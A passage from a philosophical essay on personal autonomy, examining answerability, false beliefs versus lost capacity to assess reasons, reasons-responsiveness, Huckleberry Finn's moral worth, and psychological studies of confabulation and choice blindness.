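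Westlund says that an answerable person is "responsive" to criticism, and whether the woman is autonomous depends on what "responsive" means. If sincere willingness is enough, she is autonomous even though no reason against the norm could ever move her, and she differs from the second woman mainly in being more polite. If responsiveness includes the ability to appreciate a good objection, Westlund's condition includes much of Benson's early condition, and Westlund, like Benson, needs to know which objections are good. The more demanding reading fits her remarks about humility better, because there is little point in being open to discovering that one's commitments are indefensible if one could never discover it.

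Stoljar raised a different problem, about people who never meet a critic. In places where girls get no education and nobody questions the norms they live by, a disposition to answer critics might never show or even develop, since people acquire it through schooling and open debate. Westlund had presented her condition as less demanding than requiring people to reflect on each desire, but for many oppressed women it could be more demanding.

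Westlund answered that most cultures are complex enough to give people some basis for criticism. Where they don't, there is still a difference between a woman who would reconsider if challenged and one who wouldn't. She added that most of us have some deeply held values that nobody has ever questioned, and that we don't lose our autonomy for that reason. Her reply is persuasive about people who already have the disposition, but it doesn't answer Stoljar's worry about how they would acquire it. Westlund can treat the difficulty of acquiring it as an explanation of how oppression damages autonomy, and she allows that such damage may be more common than we would like to think.

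### Beliefs at bedrock, and a flowerpot

Killmister argues that answerability rules out some people who are autonomous and lets in others who are not. The first group includes people whose reasons have run out because they have reached their most basic beliefs. In a 2003 paper, Westlund described an "Anti-Feminist" who shares the Deferential Wife's attitude to subservience but has reasons of her own for it. If the Anti-Feminist only cites the Bible and won't say more, Westlund thinks she is resisting discussion and isn't autonomous. Killmister replies that people often have nothing more to say about their basic beliefs. Julie, who left her partner when he suggested breast implants, might have acted on an unshakeable belief that women should not mutilate their bodies. She would then fail the test too, and by that standard she would be less autonomous the more deeply she was committed to her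 belief.

Someone can run out of reasons without refusing to listen. Julie could admit she has no further argument and still be willing to hear from a friend who had implants after cancer treatment. But Killmister's objection still applies to people who are certain of their view, as most of us are certain that cruelty is wrong. A competence theorist can say that a closed mind is a defect only when there is good reason to reconsider. Westlund can't say this without judging the belief itself, so if Julie won't listen, Westlund has to treat her the same way as the Anti-Feminist.

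To show that the theories wrongly count some people as autonomous, Killmister uses a case from Albert Moll's study of hypnosis. Moll told a hypnotised man that after waking he was to take a flowerpot from the window, wrap it in a cloth, put it on the sofa and bow to it three times. The man did so, and when Moll asked why, he explained that the plant had looked cold, that the sofa was near the fire, and that he had bowed because he was pleased with his bright idea. He was willing to speak for what he had done but was clearly not autonomous in doing it, whether or not people's explanations are usually more accurate than his.

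Benson deals with such cases by adding conditions that exclude mind control and a substantial lack of information. Killmister thinks these conditions are enough to explain the cases, which makes claiming authority redundant. The case of the physician's wife shows that claiming authority still explains part of what autonomy requires, though not all of it. She has false information about her own health, so a condition about information might exclude her without any mention of authority. But people have false information about many things and still govern themselves. If her husband had misled her about the price of coal, she would have budgeted badly but remained fully engaged in her life. We can't explain why the false diagnosis does so much more damage without mentioning how it changes her view of her own fitness to answer to others.

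The answers given by the man with the flowerpot are not connected to his actions. Suppose someone had first persuaded him that the plant was warm enough. If he would have wrapped it up anyway, his willingness to discuss the matter made no difference to what he did. A requirement of control like the one in Benson's dissertation would solve this problem in Westlund's theory. An answerable person would then have to be able to act differently when a critic gave her a good reason to, which she could hardly do without being able to recognise the reason as good.

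## False belief compared with the loss of the capacity to assess reasons

Anyone who thinks autonomy requires the ability to recognise reasons must explain how missing a reason affects a person's autonomy. Even competent people can judge wrongly, as Benson allowed, so much depends on why the person missed the reason. She may have been wrong about a fact she could easily have checked, nobody at the time may have known the fact, or someone may have lied to her. She may also have known all the facts but been unable to see them as reasons.

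### Four ways to miss a reason

Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, describes an ordinary mistake, adapted from real events in Ohio in 2000. Seamus grew up in Scotland and knows North American animals only from Disney cartoons, so he thinks raccoons are three to five inches long. When he first meets real ones, he takes them for monsters and rings the police. He doesn't realise that the animals are a normal size, which is a good reason not to ring. But his capacity to assess reasons seems intact, since a giant raccoon would be worth reporting, and he would presumably apologise and hang up if the officer told him how big raccoons are.

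*Beyond History* (Weimer, 2009) describes a fourteenth-century alchemist who wants to turn lead into gold. He collects what information there is, thinks about it rationally and plans his experiments, but nothing available to him could give him a better plan or show him that he is wasting his time. Taylor mentions an eighteenth-century surgeon who can't sterilise his operating theatre because he has no concept of sterilisation. Although the surgeon may look closer to incapacity, since nobody can weigh a reason he has no concept of, he already cares whether his patients live and could see why he should boil his instruments if someone taught him about germs.

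Weimer quotes the philosopher Alfred Mele's example of a deceived king, George, who wants above all to do what is best for his kingdom. All his information, including how his measures are working, comes from his staff, who are enriching themselves at the people's expense. They know what he cares about, so they tell him whatever falsehoods will lead him to make the decisions they want. George can still judge reasons. If an honest minister showed him a starving village, he would treat it as a reason to change the law. The staff rely on this ability, because their lies would be useless if he did not respond to what he takes to be reasons.

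Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, quotes an English judge who found that a patient's anorexia made her "incapable of weighing the advantages and disadvantages of eating in any meaningful way". Such a patient may know the medical facts as well as her doctors do, so repeating them would not help. Weimer's example of Beth, a heroin addict, involves a wider loss. Her addiction has removed her ability to reflect rationally on her life, so when she takes the drug, her craving is not overriding any judgment against it. A patient with anorexia may still judge well about everything except food and weight. If Benson was right about his student, she resembles the patient in this respect, though she need not be ill.

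Mele's theory treats a lack of information and a lack of "executive qualities" as separate obstacles to autonomous deliberation. He uses this term for the skills, capacities and habits that make deliberation reliable. Someone may lack them if, for example, she habitually gives too much weight to evidence for what she already believes. George has the skills but lacks the information.

English law relies on a similar distinction. Lord Donaldson said in a judgment that competent patients may refuse treatment even if their reasons are irrational or "non-existent". The Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires that patients be able to weigh the relevant information. Pugh finds the two in tension but not contradictory. Fallibilism about competence can reconcile them, because people who are able to weigh information may weigh it badly or not at all.

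One way to separate the cases is to imagine supplying the missing facts. Seamus, the alchemist, the surgeon and George would then recognise the reasons they had missed, but the patient already has the facts, so supplying them would not help. In practice, a long deception may produce an incapacity. If George's courtiers had brought him up from infancy to think that peasants' suffering did not matter, he might visit the starving village, see everything and still find no reason to act.

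### Does false belief itself reduce autonomy?

George keeps his critical competence, but he may lose his autonomy for some other reason, and Mele thinks he does. Mele calls agents "informationally cut off" if their information leaves them with no control over whether they succeed in the part of life that concerns them, in the sense that no plan they could make would raise their chances above mere luck, even if they carried it out perfectly. *Autonomy and Beliefs* (Mele 2022) defends the same general view with the example of a woman who loses her savings to the person who deceived her into investing them. Mele thinks we may correctly say that she made the investment nonautonomously.

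Weimer replies that Mele confuses pursuing a goal autonomously with achieving it. By Mele's test the alchemist isn't autonomous in his alchemy, although he chose his goal, thought hard about how to reach it and acted on his conclusions. Weimer requires only that people have access to information from which they could make a plan they would rationally consider promising and feasible. The alchemist meets this condition, and so does the deceived George, who on this view lacks only success. George would meet it even if he had accurate reports on his desk and neglected to read them, because he had the opportunity to use them.

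Taylor agrees with Weimer about the alchemist but not about George. He rejects what he calls the Standard View, that people are less autonomous if they act without knowing a "deal-breaker", a fact that would have changed their decision. He begins with a patient who refuses any drug with sexual side effects. The patient's physician wants him to treat his high blood pressure, so she lies and says that the drug she is prescribing has none. Nearly everyone would agree that her lie compromises his autonomy. One explanation is that he has a false belief about the drug. If so, an honest mistake by the physician would have compromised his autonomy just as much, because he would have had the same belief.

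Taylor quotes an argument for the Standard View from the philosopher Sarah Buss. Buss argues that if someone authorises herself to do something because she mistakenly thinks it will avoid a certain result, then in a clear sense she has not authorised herself to bring about that result. By this reasoning, the patient authorised himself to treat his blood pressure without side effects, but he did something else.

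Taylor's main objection is that the Standard View makes a person's autonomy depend on facts outside that person. Whether Seamus directs himself to ring the police is a question about Seamus, and the size of raccoons, which determines whether his belief is false, has no bearing on it. Two people could think and decide in exactly the same way, and the Standard View would count one as more autonomous because his beliefs happened to be true. Taylor also thinks the view makes autonomy depend on success. Someone might pay for a brand-name medicine without knowing that her insurance would cover a chemically identical one. She would have chosen differently if she had known, but it seems absurd to say that she was not fully autonomous when she bought it.

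Taylor still holds that deception compromises autonomy, because a successful deceiver takes over the decision. On his theory, George does not rule autonomously, because his staff decide what he will do. To show that the deceiver's intentions matter, Taylor adds two more physicians. One believes that the drug has no sexual side effects and tells her patient so. The other knows about the side effects but, because she is lazy and doesn't care whether her patient takes the drug, gives him a list that accidentally omits them. She would tell him the truth if he asked her directly. Taylor thinks neither patient loses any autonomy, although both have the same false belief as the patient whose physician lied.

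Taylor can't rule out all facts about the outside world, since a physician's intentions are such a fact for her patient. He allows these intentions to count because they concern the patient's own mental states. But the fact that Seamus's belief is false also concerns one of his mental states, so this restriction alone doesn't exclude it. Taylor also needs the claim that losing self-direction means being directed by someone else, and he acknowledges that some philosophers reject this account of autonomy.

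Weimer argues against it with another of Mele's examples. Suppose that freak electromagnetic fields in the Bermuda Triangle erase a woman's values and replace them with others. She seems no more autonomous with respect to her new values than if brainwashers had implanted them, although nobody intended the change. Weimer thinks we should treat information the same way, so if being misinformed by accident would not have deprived George of autonomy, being lied to does not either.

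One could resist this by pointing out that deceivers act to stop their victims from finding out. The alchemist would be free to learn from a better theory of metals if he came across one, whereas George's staff would forge another report if he began to doubt the first. Pugh similarly suggests in a note that deceivers often work to keep us from discovering the truth, and so leave fewer ways in which we could have come to know it. Jovchevski, in *False Beliefs and the Epistemic Conditions for Autonomy*, takes the middle position that a false belief alone does not make an action non-autonomous, but some false beliefs do if another person intended them to make the agent choose worse means to her ends.

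Part of the dispute depends on how one describes the action. In Mele's example, Dan gives away a surprise party. He intentionally says what he says about the party, but he does not intentionally ruin the surprise. In the same way, the patient may autonomously try to treat his blood pressure without autonomously exposing himself to the side effects. Taylor similarly says that people can be autonomous in attempting something they fail to do. He imagines a woman who objects on religious grounds to cutting human skin and who agrees to a lung biopsy because she thinks it only involves a tube down her throat. He says that her attempt to consent is autonomous but that she has not consented to the biopsy. A defender of the Standard View would say that her autonomy was compromised, but both would conclude that her doctor should have told her about the incision.

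Taylor's objection is much weaker against a requirement of competence than against a requirement of true belief. It applies to Stoljar's view if she holds that merely accepting a false norm makes a woman less autonomous. But whether someone can recognise reasons is a fact about her, even though we need to know something about the world, or about value, to say which reasons she ought to be able to recognise.

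### Deciding and carrying out a decision

Suzy Killmister also thinks that some false beliefs reduce autonomy. In a passage of "Autonomy and False Beliefs" (2013) that Pugh quotes, she argues that an action can't be autonomous unless it is "appropriately connected to the motivation behind it". A false belief can break that connection, but an action can fail and still be autonomous. In her example, Jill tries to kill Jack by hitting him over the head with a crowbar and fails. Killmister thinks Jill acts autonomously because poor information did not cause her failure. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Killmister's later theory divides autonomy into three dimensions, one of which is "self-realisation", and one way people fall short of it is by failing to do what they intend because of a false belief.

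Pugh tries to explain why philosophers have such different intuitions about these cases. He distinguishes the decisional dimension of autonomy, which concerns whether people make their own decisions, from the practical dimension, which concerns whether they can act on them. In his example, Sheila is thirsty and fills a glass from her kitchen tap. She has every reason to think that the water will quench her thirst, but it is contaminated. Her desire is her own and her belief is rational, so nothing is wrong with how she reflected. But because her belief is false, her action will not get her what she wants.

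Pugh thinks that Sheila's false belief affects her decision as well as her ability to carry it out, because deciding autonomously includes both reflecting on what one is doing and understanding it. He uses the practical dimension to determine how much understanding she needs. If she could not act effectively without a certain true belief, then she also needs that belief to decide autonomously. Her false belief therefore leaves the reflective part of her decision intact but damages the part that depends on understanding. Whether philosophers call her autonomous will depend on whether they require understanding in addition to reflection.

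To determine which beliefs matter, Pugh asks whether there is a nearby possible world, meaning a situation only slightly different from the actual one, in which the agent succeeds with the same beliefs. If there is, her false belief is not to blame for her failure. Jill passes this test because she could have killed Jack with the same beliefs and a better swing. So does a patient who consents to an operation believing that a very rare side effect won't occur, even if it does, because in most nearby worlds it doesn't. If there is no nearby world in which the agent succeeds with those beliefs, her ignorance is enough to undermine her autonomy. Pugh leaves open whether ignorance might also undermine autonomy in other cases.

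The result of the test depends on which facts one holds fixed. In some nearby world, it seems, Sheila's tap water is clean and she quenches her thirst while holding the same beliefs. Pugh counts her as failing, so he must be holding the contamination fixed. But he lets the physiology vary for a patient whose unusual physiology guarantees a side effect, and says the patient passes. He needs some reason for treating contaminated water differently from unusual physiology. Without one, the test's results may only reflect the verdicts we had already reached about each case.

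Pugh also points out that patients can have accurate information and not appreciate that it applies to them. A man might correctly tell his surgeon that one patient in twenty never walks properly again after the operation, but never imagine that he could be that patient. He has no false belief that the surgeon could correct by repeating the figure. He may still be competent, since talking to someone who had the operation might be enough to make him appreciate the risk. Benson thought his student lacked this kind of appreciation, so a test of competence can't only check what people know.

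### Receptivity and reactivity

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), a book on moral responsibility, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offer a way to describe such abilities. They ask whether the process that actually leads to a person's action responds to reasons. To test this, we keep the process the same, whether it is careful deliberation or an irresistible craving, and consider what she would do if there were other reasons.

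They called the standard that people must meet "moderate reasons-responsiveness". It has two parts:

- Receptivity is the capacity to recognise the reasons that exist. Fischer and Ravizza require it to be regular, which means that the person would recognise reasons in an understandable pattern that is at least minimally grounded in reality. The pattern has to include some moral reasons.
- Reactivity is the capacity to choose and act on the reasons one recognises. It only has to be weak. There must be at least one possible situation in which the same process operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the person does otherwise for that reason.

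A single correct answer does not show regular receptivity. Suppose a woman says that she would not pay a thousand pounds for a concert ticket because it costs too much, but that she would happily pay two thousand. Unless she can explain this, we would doubt that she understands price as a reason, even though her first answer was right. We have to look at which reasons she would recognise across a range of cases.

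Weak reactivity is much easier to satisfy. Fischer and Ravizza thought that if someone would act on one sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same process could respond to any such reason. Mele objected with the example of a man with agoraphobia who would leave his house only if it were on fire. Escaping a fire shows that he can respond to one very strong reason, but not that he could make himself go to a wedding next door.

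The distinction between receptivity and reactivity also applies to autonomy. The awareness and appreciation of standards that Benson required in 1990 are a form of receptivity, while the control he required in his dissertation is close to reactivity. An addict who sees that she has good reason to stop but can't is receptive without being reactive. The patient with anorexia fails at receptivity first, at least where eating is concerned. In some people the two are harder to separate. According to the abstract of Killmister's talk *Autonomy Under Epistemic Limitations* (2015), we can learn the truth and still have contrary beliefs drive our feelings and actions. If Benson's student came to agree that her looks did not determine her worth but still felt ashamed of them, she would be receptive in only one sense.

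The thresholds are harder to transfer. Fischer and Ravizza included moral reasons because they wanted to know whom we may hold morally responsible. Benson's student mostly misses reasons that concern her own good, and she could miss these even if she recognised every moral reason. Weak reactivity also seems insufficient for self-government. Perhaps we may blame someone who would have resisted a temptation in only one unlikely situation, but it would be strange to say that she governs her own life in that respect.

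Fischer and Ravizza gave no general rule for distinguishing one process from another, so anyone applying the theory must also decide how finely to divide the student's thinking before judging whether she is competent. If she uses the same process to think about her looks as about everything else, that process is mostly receptive and she will probably count as competent. If she uses a separate process to think about her looks, it may hardly be receptive at all.

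### Errors that a competent person can't prevent

A person can meet even the highest standard of receptivity and reactivity to reasons and still make mistakes. In "The Fallibility Paradox" (2019), Chandra Sripada used this against theories like Fischer and Ravizza's. He imagined a woman doing a fairly demanding psychological task over a long series of trials. She is deeply committed to doing her best, and the processes that produce her answers are extremely reliable, so she counts as reasons-responsive on every trial. She will still occasionally make an error. These theories seem to imply that she is responsible for her errors because she was reasons-responsive when she made them. Sripada found this hard to believe, since she is powerless to prevent rare errors. He considered several replies and rejected them.

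Suppose she has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each trial right and that the trials are independent. Over 5,000 trials, we should expect about five errors. The chance that she makes none is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7 per cent, so she is almost certain to make at least one. She can't remove that risk by caring more, because she is already trying as hard as she can.

Although some error was nearly inevitable, no particular error was. She could have got right any one of the trials she got wrong, in the sense that her mind might have worked properly on that trial too. But that doesn't mean there was anything she could have done to make sure it would. If responsibility for an error requires that kind of control, the paradox remains.

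It is much less of a threat to Benson's fallibilism, since Sripada's example is an especially clear case of a competent person making mistakes. It would be absurd to say that she loses her competence on trial 812 and gets it back on trial 813. Saying that she remained competent when she made the error does not require showing that she could have prevented it or blaming her for it, since the question here is whether she governs herself.

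The paradox shows that having the capacity isn't the same as controlling every exercise of it. A proofreader might leave out a comma because she thinks the sentence reads better without it. If she is wrong, the mistake is still hers, because she acted on her own judgment. If she simply fails to notice that a comma is missing, she never decides to leave it out. She governs herself in proofreading, but it is doubtful that she governs herself in missing that comma. Fallibilists can therefore count her bad judgment as her own without having to say the same about her slip.

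### Two agents with the same score

A person's overall error rate is a poor guide to her competence. In an invented example, two agents, A and B, each face 100 relevant reasons, ten in each of ten subjects, and each misses 20. A misses two in every subject, while B misses all ten in two subjects. When someone explains the missed reasons to them, A grasps 15 of hers and B grasps none of his.

| | A | B |
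|---|---|---|
| Reasons recognised at first | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Subjects in which the agent missed every reason | 0 | 2 |
| Missed reasons grasped after an explanation | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reasons recognised in the end | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

They would look equally competent on a test that reported only the first row. But A seems to have some ability in every subject and to make mistakes in using it, while B seems to judge perfectly in eight subjects and to be unable to judge at all in two. If one of those two subjects were his own worth, B would be rather like Benson's student. We should trust B in his eight good subjects and A in the other two, where A will be right most of the time and B never will be.

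The pattern of B's errors is very unlikely to be bad luck. If he had an independent one-in-five chance of missing each reason, the probability that he would miss all ten in a given subject would be about one in ten million. Something about those two subjects must explain the pattern, but the explanation could be ignorance. A brilliant doctor who had never heard of Japanese etiquette might miss every reason relevant to how to behave at a tea ceremony, and an hour's teaching might correct that.

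A's pattern is also less reassuring than it looks, because it depends on how we sorted the reasons. Suppose the two reasons she misses in each subject (money, work, health, friendship and so on) are always the ones that concern her own needs. If we sorted the reasons by whose interests were at stake, we would find a single large gap. Random errors would rarely fall so evenly across ten subjects, which is a reason to look for something the missed reasons have in common.

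A grasps most of the reasons once someone points them out, as we would expect if her errors were due to ignorance or inattention. But people can agree with an explanation without understanding it, as a deferential person might to please whoever is giving it. A would have to apply the reasons to new cases before we could be sure that she had grasped them. Even then, she might have acquired the ability during the explanation, as children do when they learn, so her success wouldn't prove that she had it before.

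B's failure is no more conclusive. The explanation may have been poor, or he may have had good grounds to distrust the person who gave it. If King George's courtiers had warned him that the honest minister was a traitor, he might reject every true thing the minister said and still be competent. The list of reasons may also have been wrong, and B may have correctly concluded that some of the items on it were not reasons.

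The two tests are more useful together because they tend to fail for different reasons. Ignorance can produce a gap like B's, but a good explanation should close it. Distrust can make an explanation fail, but it doesn't usually explain why someone missed every reason in two subjects before anyone had said anything to him. If several people B trusted explained the reasons in different ways, and he could repeat the relevant facts accurately but still grasped none of the reasons, we could reasonably conclude that he can't recognise reasons of those kinds. Even then, the loss might not be permanent, since an experience might still teach him to recognise them.

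## Acting for reasons one does not recognise

People often respond well to reasons they could not name. A nurse may call a doctor because something seems wrong with a patient, and only later realise that she had noticed the colour of his lips. If she acts well and the decision is her own, perhaps people can govern themselves without recognising the reasons on which they act. Philosophers usually discuss this possibility through the example of Huckleberry Finn, who does the right thing and is ashamed of it.

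### Huck and Jim

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Everyone Huck knows thinks helping a slave escape is stealing. Huck also believes in loyalty to friends, but he thinks property rights outweigh it. He looks for an excuse to protect Jim, can't find one and sets off to turn him in. When he meets some slave hunters, he finds he can't. He calls himself weak and decides he might as well give up on being good.

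Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, argued that whether Huck deserves praise depends on what stopped him from betraying Jim. If it was a mechanism like the one that makes people favour animals with big eyes, he didn't act for a reason. But Huck has lived alongside Jim, seen how alike they are and, to his own surprise, apologised to him. On Arpaly's preferred reading, Huck has come to perceive Jim as a person without ever thinking so in words, and that perception is largely why he can't betray him. He acts for a good moral reason without knowing that it is good or that he is acting on it.

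Arpaly contrasts Huck with Ron, an extremist who believes that killing is wrong only if the victim is Jewish. Ron would like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but holds back because he wants to do the right thing. He is sure that he acts for a moral reason, but Tamara's ethnicity is not what makes killing her wrong. So a person can know what moved him and still be wrong about whether it was a good reason. On Arpaly's reading, Huck responds to a good reason without recognising that it moves him or that it is good.

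Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Twain's Huck has the condition Arpaly attributes to him, which Holton calls "moral blindsight", after patients who can steer round obstacles they say they can't see. When Twain read the episode aloud on tour in 1895, he added a line in which Huck "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". If Huck can't tell, he is confused and no longer has a judgment to act against. Clarke, in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (2020), also argues that a careful reading of the novel does not support the lesson Arpaly draws from it.

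Arpaly replies that her argument does not depend on what Twain meant. This is fair, but Holton's other point is about people in general. Huck knows that he and Jim trust each other, and he can see how he treats Jim. That gives him grounds for thinking there is something good about protecting Jim, so we would need to explain why he doesn't draw that conclusion. Self-deception is an unlikely explanation, because it usually makes people look better to themselves. Holton claims only that moral blindsight would be surprising, not that it is impossible.

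Arpaly's later paper *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways* offers a less dramatic case. Ted sees that his friend Clarissa is having a crisis and buys her a drink, which he correctly thinks will help her relax and talk, although he believes that drinking is immoral. Ted is much more believable than Huck but much less of a problem for Benson, because he knows why he bought the drink and treats Clarissa's wellbeing as a reason for buying it. His mistake is about what morality forbids, and competent people can make such mistakes. Arpaly says that a false moral belief isn't evidence of incompetence, since otherwise we might have to conclude that competent people are a minority.

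### Is Huck autonomous?

Even if Huck deserves praise, he may not be autonomous. Arpaly, in *Responsibility, Applied Ethics, and Complex Autonomy Theories*, points out that many theories count far fewer actions as autonomous than we hold people responsible for. She takes an example from the philosopher David Velleman. A man meets a friend to settle a small disagreement, loses his temper and ends the friendship. He later realises that his grievances had built up until he had in effect already decided to end it. Velleman attributes the break to the man's resentment rather than to the man himself. In Arpaly's version, the friend has been behaving worse and worse, and the man has been refusing to notice. We might then praise the man for the break, even though he did not plan it and it happened in the same way.

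On Frankfurt's theory, Huck looks like an unwilling addict. He wants his sense of duty to move him, but something else does. Christman's test is harder to apply, because it depends on how Huck would feel about his reluctance if he knew where it came from. He might still be ashamed of it, or he might remember his days on the raft and decide he was glad to be Jim's friend. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* offers a theory on which autonomous actions come from a person's substantive commitments, whatever procedure of reflection she follows. Huck probably counts as more autonomous on that theory, since his friendship with Jim looks like such a commitment.

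Huck has made two separate mistakes. He is wrong about himself, because he thinks he spared Jim out of weakness, and he is wrong about what he had reason to do, because he thinks that sparing Jim was wrong. An accurate view of himself would correct only the first mistake. He would know that he had responded to Jim as a person, but he would still believe he should have turned him in. If we corrected only the second, he would be glad that Jim was free but think he had helped him by accident.

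Huck can't use what he has perceived, and this matters for self-government. Suppose a stranger escaping from slavery asks him for help the next day. If Huck had recognised that Jim was a person whom nobody could own, he could see that the same was true of the stranger. Because he has only a feeling about Jim, he may well turn the stranger in. He also can't defend the feeling against his conscience, and the feeling prevails on the raft only because it happens to be strong enough at the time.

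His action still differs from acting on a craving. If his reluctance comes from perceiving Jim as a person, it depends on something about Jim that really is a reason to help him. Huck is in one sense receptive to that reason, like a person who slows down on ice, but he can't assess it. He seems to have only part of the competence that Benson required. Most plausibly, he governs himself in this episode less than he would if he understood his reason, but more than he would if he were merely squeamish.

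### Skill without deliberation

Much of what people do well involves no deliberation, so a theory that required them to think about their reasons every time they acted would leave hardly anyone autonomous. Peter Railton argued in "Practical Competence and Fluent Agency" (2009) that acting for a reason cannot always require deliberating first. Deliberating is itself an action, so if it did, deliberating for a reason would require earlier deliberation about whether and how to deliberate, and nobody could ever begin. At some point people must respond to reasons directly, through skills they have acquired. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road brakes before she has thought about the child who may follow it.

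Holton points out that to turn right, a cyclist first turns the handlebars briefly to the left, which makes the bicycle lean to the right. Most cyclists do this reliably and when they need to, with no idea that they do it. Holton uses this skill as an example against Zoë Johnson King, who argued that if people have no idea they are doing something, they do it only by accident. He doesn't think the example explains Huck's case, because a cyclist's movement is too quick to notice, whereas Huck notices that he has failed to betray Jim and worries about it afterwards.

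Benson's condition requires people to have a capacity, not to use it each time they act, so neither example refutes it. The driver didn't think about the child, but she could say that a child near the road is a reason to brake, and she would have braked less sharply if the ball had rolled out of an empty field. The cyclist doesn't know how she turns, but she knows where she is going and can judge whether it is worth going there.

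It would be different if the skill were all the driver had. *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar, 2024) mentions an argument that a squirrel can respond rationally to its evidence when it comes to believe that there is an acorn in front of it. If so, the squirrel is sensitive to reasons, but few people would call it autonomous. It can't ask whether the look of an acorn is good evidence of an acorn. The obvious candidate for the difference between them is that the driver can also examine her reasons.

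### Does examining reasons require knowing oneself?

Tyler Burge calls this ability "critical reasoning". In "Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge" (1996), he argued that nobody could have it without knowing some of their own attitudes. For example, if a woman asks herself whether she has good grounds for suspecting her brother of lying, she has to know that she suspects him and roughly what she is relying on. If she were wrong about that, she would be checking a suspicion she did not have, and her real one would stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* makes the similar point that it seems absurd to try to evaluate one's thoughts without knowing what they are.

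Burge argues that people's judgments about their own attitudes must normally be reasonable, and true. Reflecting on those attitudes makes people's thinking more rational, since it gives them some rational control over it. Reflection could not do this if those judgments were not reasonable.

Nick Byrd, a cognitive scientist, doubts the second step. In *Why Critical Reasoning Might Not Require Self-knowledge*, he points out that people can feel in control of their reasoning when they are not, and that they often reason badly about politics while feeling in control. He also thinks reflection helps in some areas and for some people, but is not generally more rational than unreflective thinking. These are good reasons to doubt that reflection always helps, but Burge can accept that it doesn't, provided it helps often enough for us to count it as a way of improving our thinking.

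A more important limit concerns what people have to know. Burge relied partly on judgments that make themselves true. For example, I cannot judge that I am now thinking that water is wet without thinking it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* reports the worry that such knowledge is "hollow", because it includes too little about one's reasons and does not even protect against simple logical errors. The woman may know for certain that she suspects her brother without knowing that she does so because he resembles a man who once cheated her.

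People can also examine reasons without examining themselves. Following Philip Pettit, Ambardekar distinguishes reasoning about one's own attitudes from reasoning about whether one claim supports another. A juror who asks whether fingerprints and alibis support a guilty verdict is reasoning in the second way, and need not consider what she believes. Benson's condition seems to require mainly this kind of reasoning. His student could ask whether straight hair is evidence of a person's worth without first finding out why she cares about hers. But to change her life in light of the answer, she would have to notice that she had been treating straight hair as evidence of worth, and Burge's argument applies to this step.

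### Stockings, faces and flats

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the early evidence on how well people know what moved them, and added studies of their own. In one, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked about it directly.

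In another study, 81 students memorised lists of word pairs. Those whose list included "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across all the word pairs, memorisation doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students explained their answers by saying, for instance, that Tide was the best-known brand. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer why they did something from common ideas about why anyone would do it, rather than observing the reason. On their view, this is why outsiders who only hear about the situation tend to give the same explanations.

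Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the experimenters had given their subjects an unfair task. The experimenters knew that the word pairs mattered because they had compared groups of people, but each student had seen only one list and could hardly know what she would have said after seeing another. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, questioned what the stockings experiment showed. Shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one unless an earlier one seemed better. If so, they chose the last pair because of how it compared with the others, and its position affected them only by setting the order of comparison. A shopper who denied choosing a pair for its position would then be correct.

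The denials are the most interesting part of the stockings study for Benson's condition. Nisbett and Wilson reported that people who denied that position had affected their choice often gave the interviewer a worried glance, as if he might be mad. These people evidently understood that being on the right doesn't make stockings better, so they could judge this consideration well even if they were wrong about whether it had influenced them.

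The people choosing stockings may still have lacked some control. If position influenced them even though they knew it was irrelevant, their judgment did not fully determine their choice. This mattered little when the stockings were identical. But an employer might know that an accent is no reason to reject an applicant and still reject him because of it, while sincerely giving his experience as her reason. She can recognise the relevant reasons, but she would fail the other requirement in Benson's dissertation, that her conduct follow her practical judgment. Because she doesn't know what moved her, she also can't correct for it.

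In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to detect mistaken explanations without comparing groups. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed at most 26 per cent of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

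He can't have chosen for that reason. The explanations of switched faces were also about as detailed, emotional and confident as the explanations of real choices, so we can't tell from the way someone talks whether she is reporting her reason or inventing it. The explanations of real choices may still have been true. A participant may have known exactly why she chose a face, forgotten it a few seconds later, and trusted the photograph more than her memory.

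The effect also appears with questions that matter more. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people how far they agreed with various moral statements, then used a trick questionnaire to reverse the meaning of two of them. When asked to explain their answers, 69 per cent of the participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said. They may have seen reasons on both sides, which is part of being competent. Or they may have been willing to accept almost any argument for a view they took to be theirs, which would be a failure to assess reasons. Because of this second possibility, the experiment bears on competence more than the one with faces does, though it doesn't show which explanation is right.

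Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs in 2013. Before some participants saw the switched face, a trained interviewer helped them recall in detail how they had made their choice. These participants detected 80 per cent of the switches. The interview may have worked partly by helping them remember the face they had chosen. Even so, the result suggests that people can often correct their ignorance of their choices with help.

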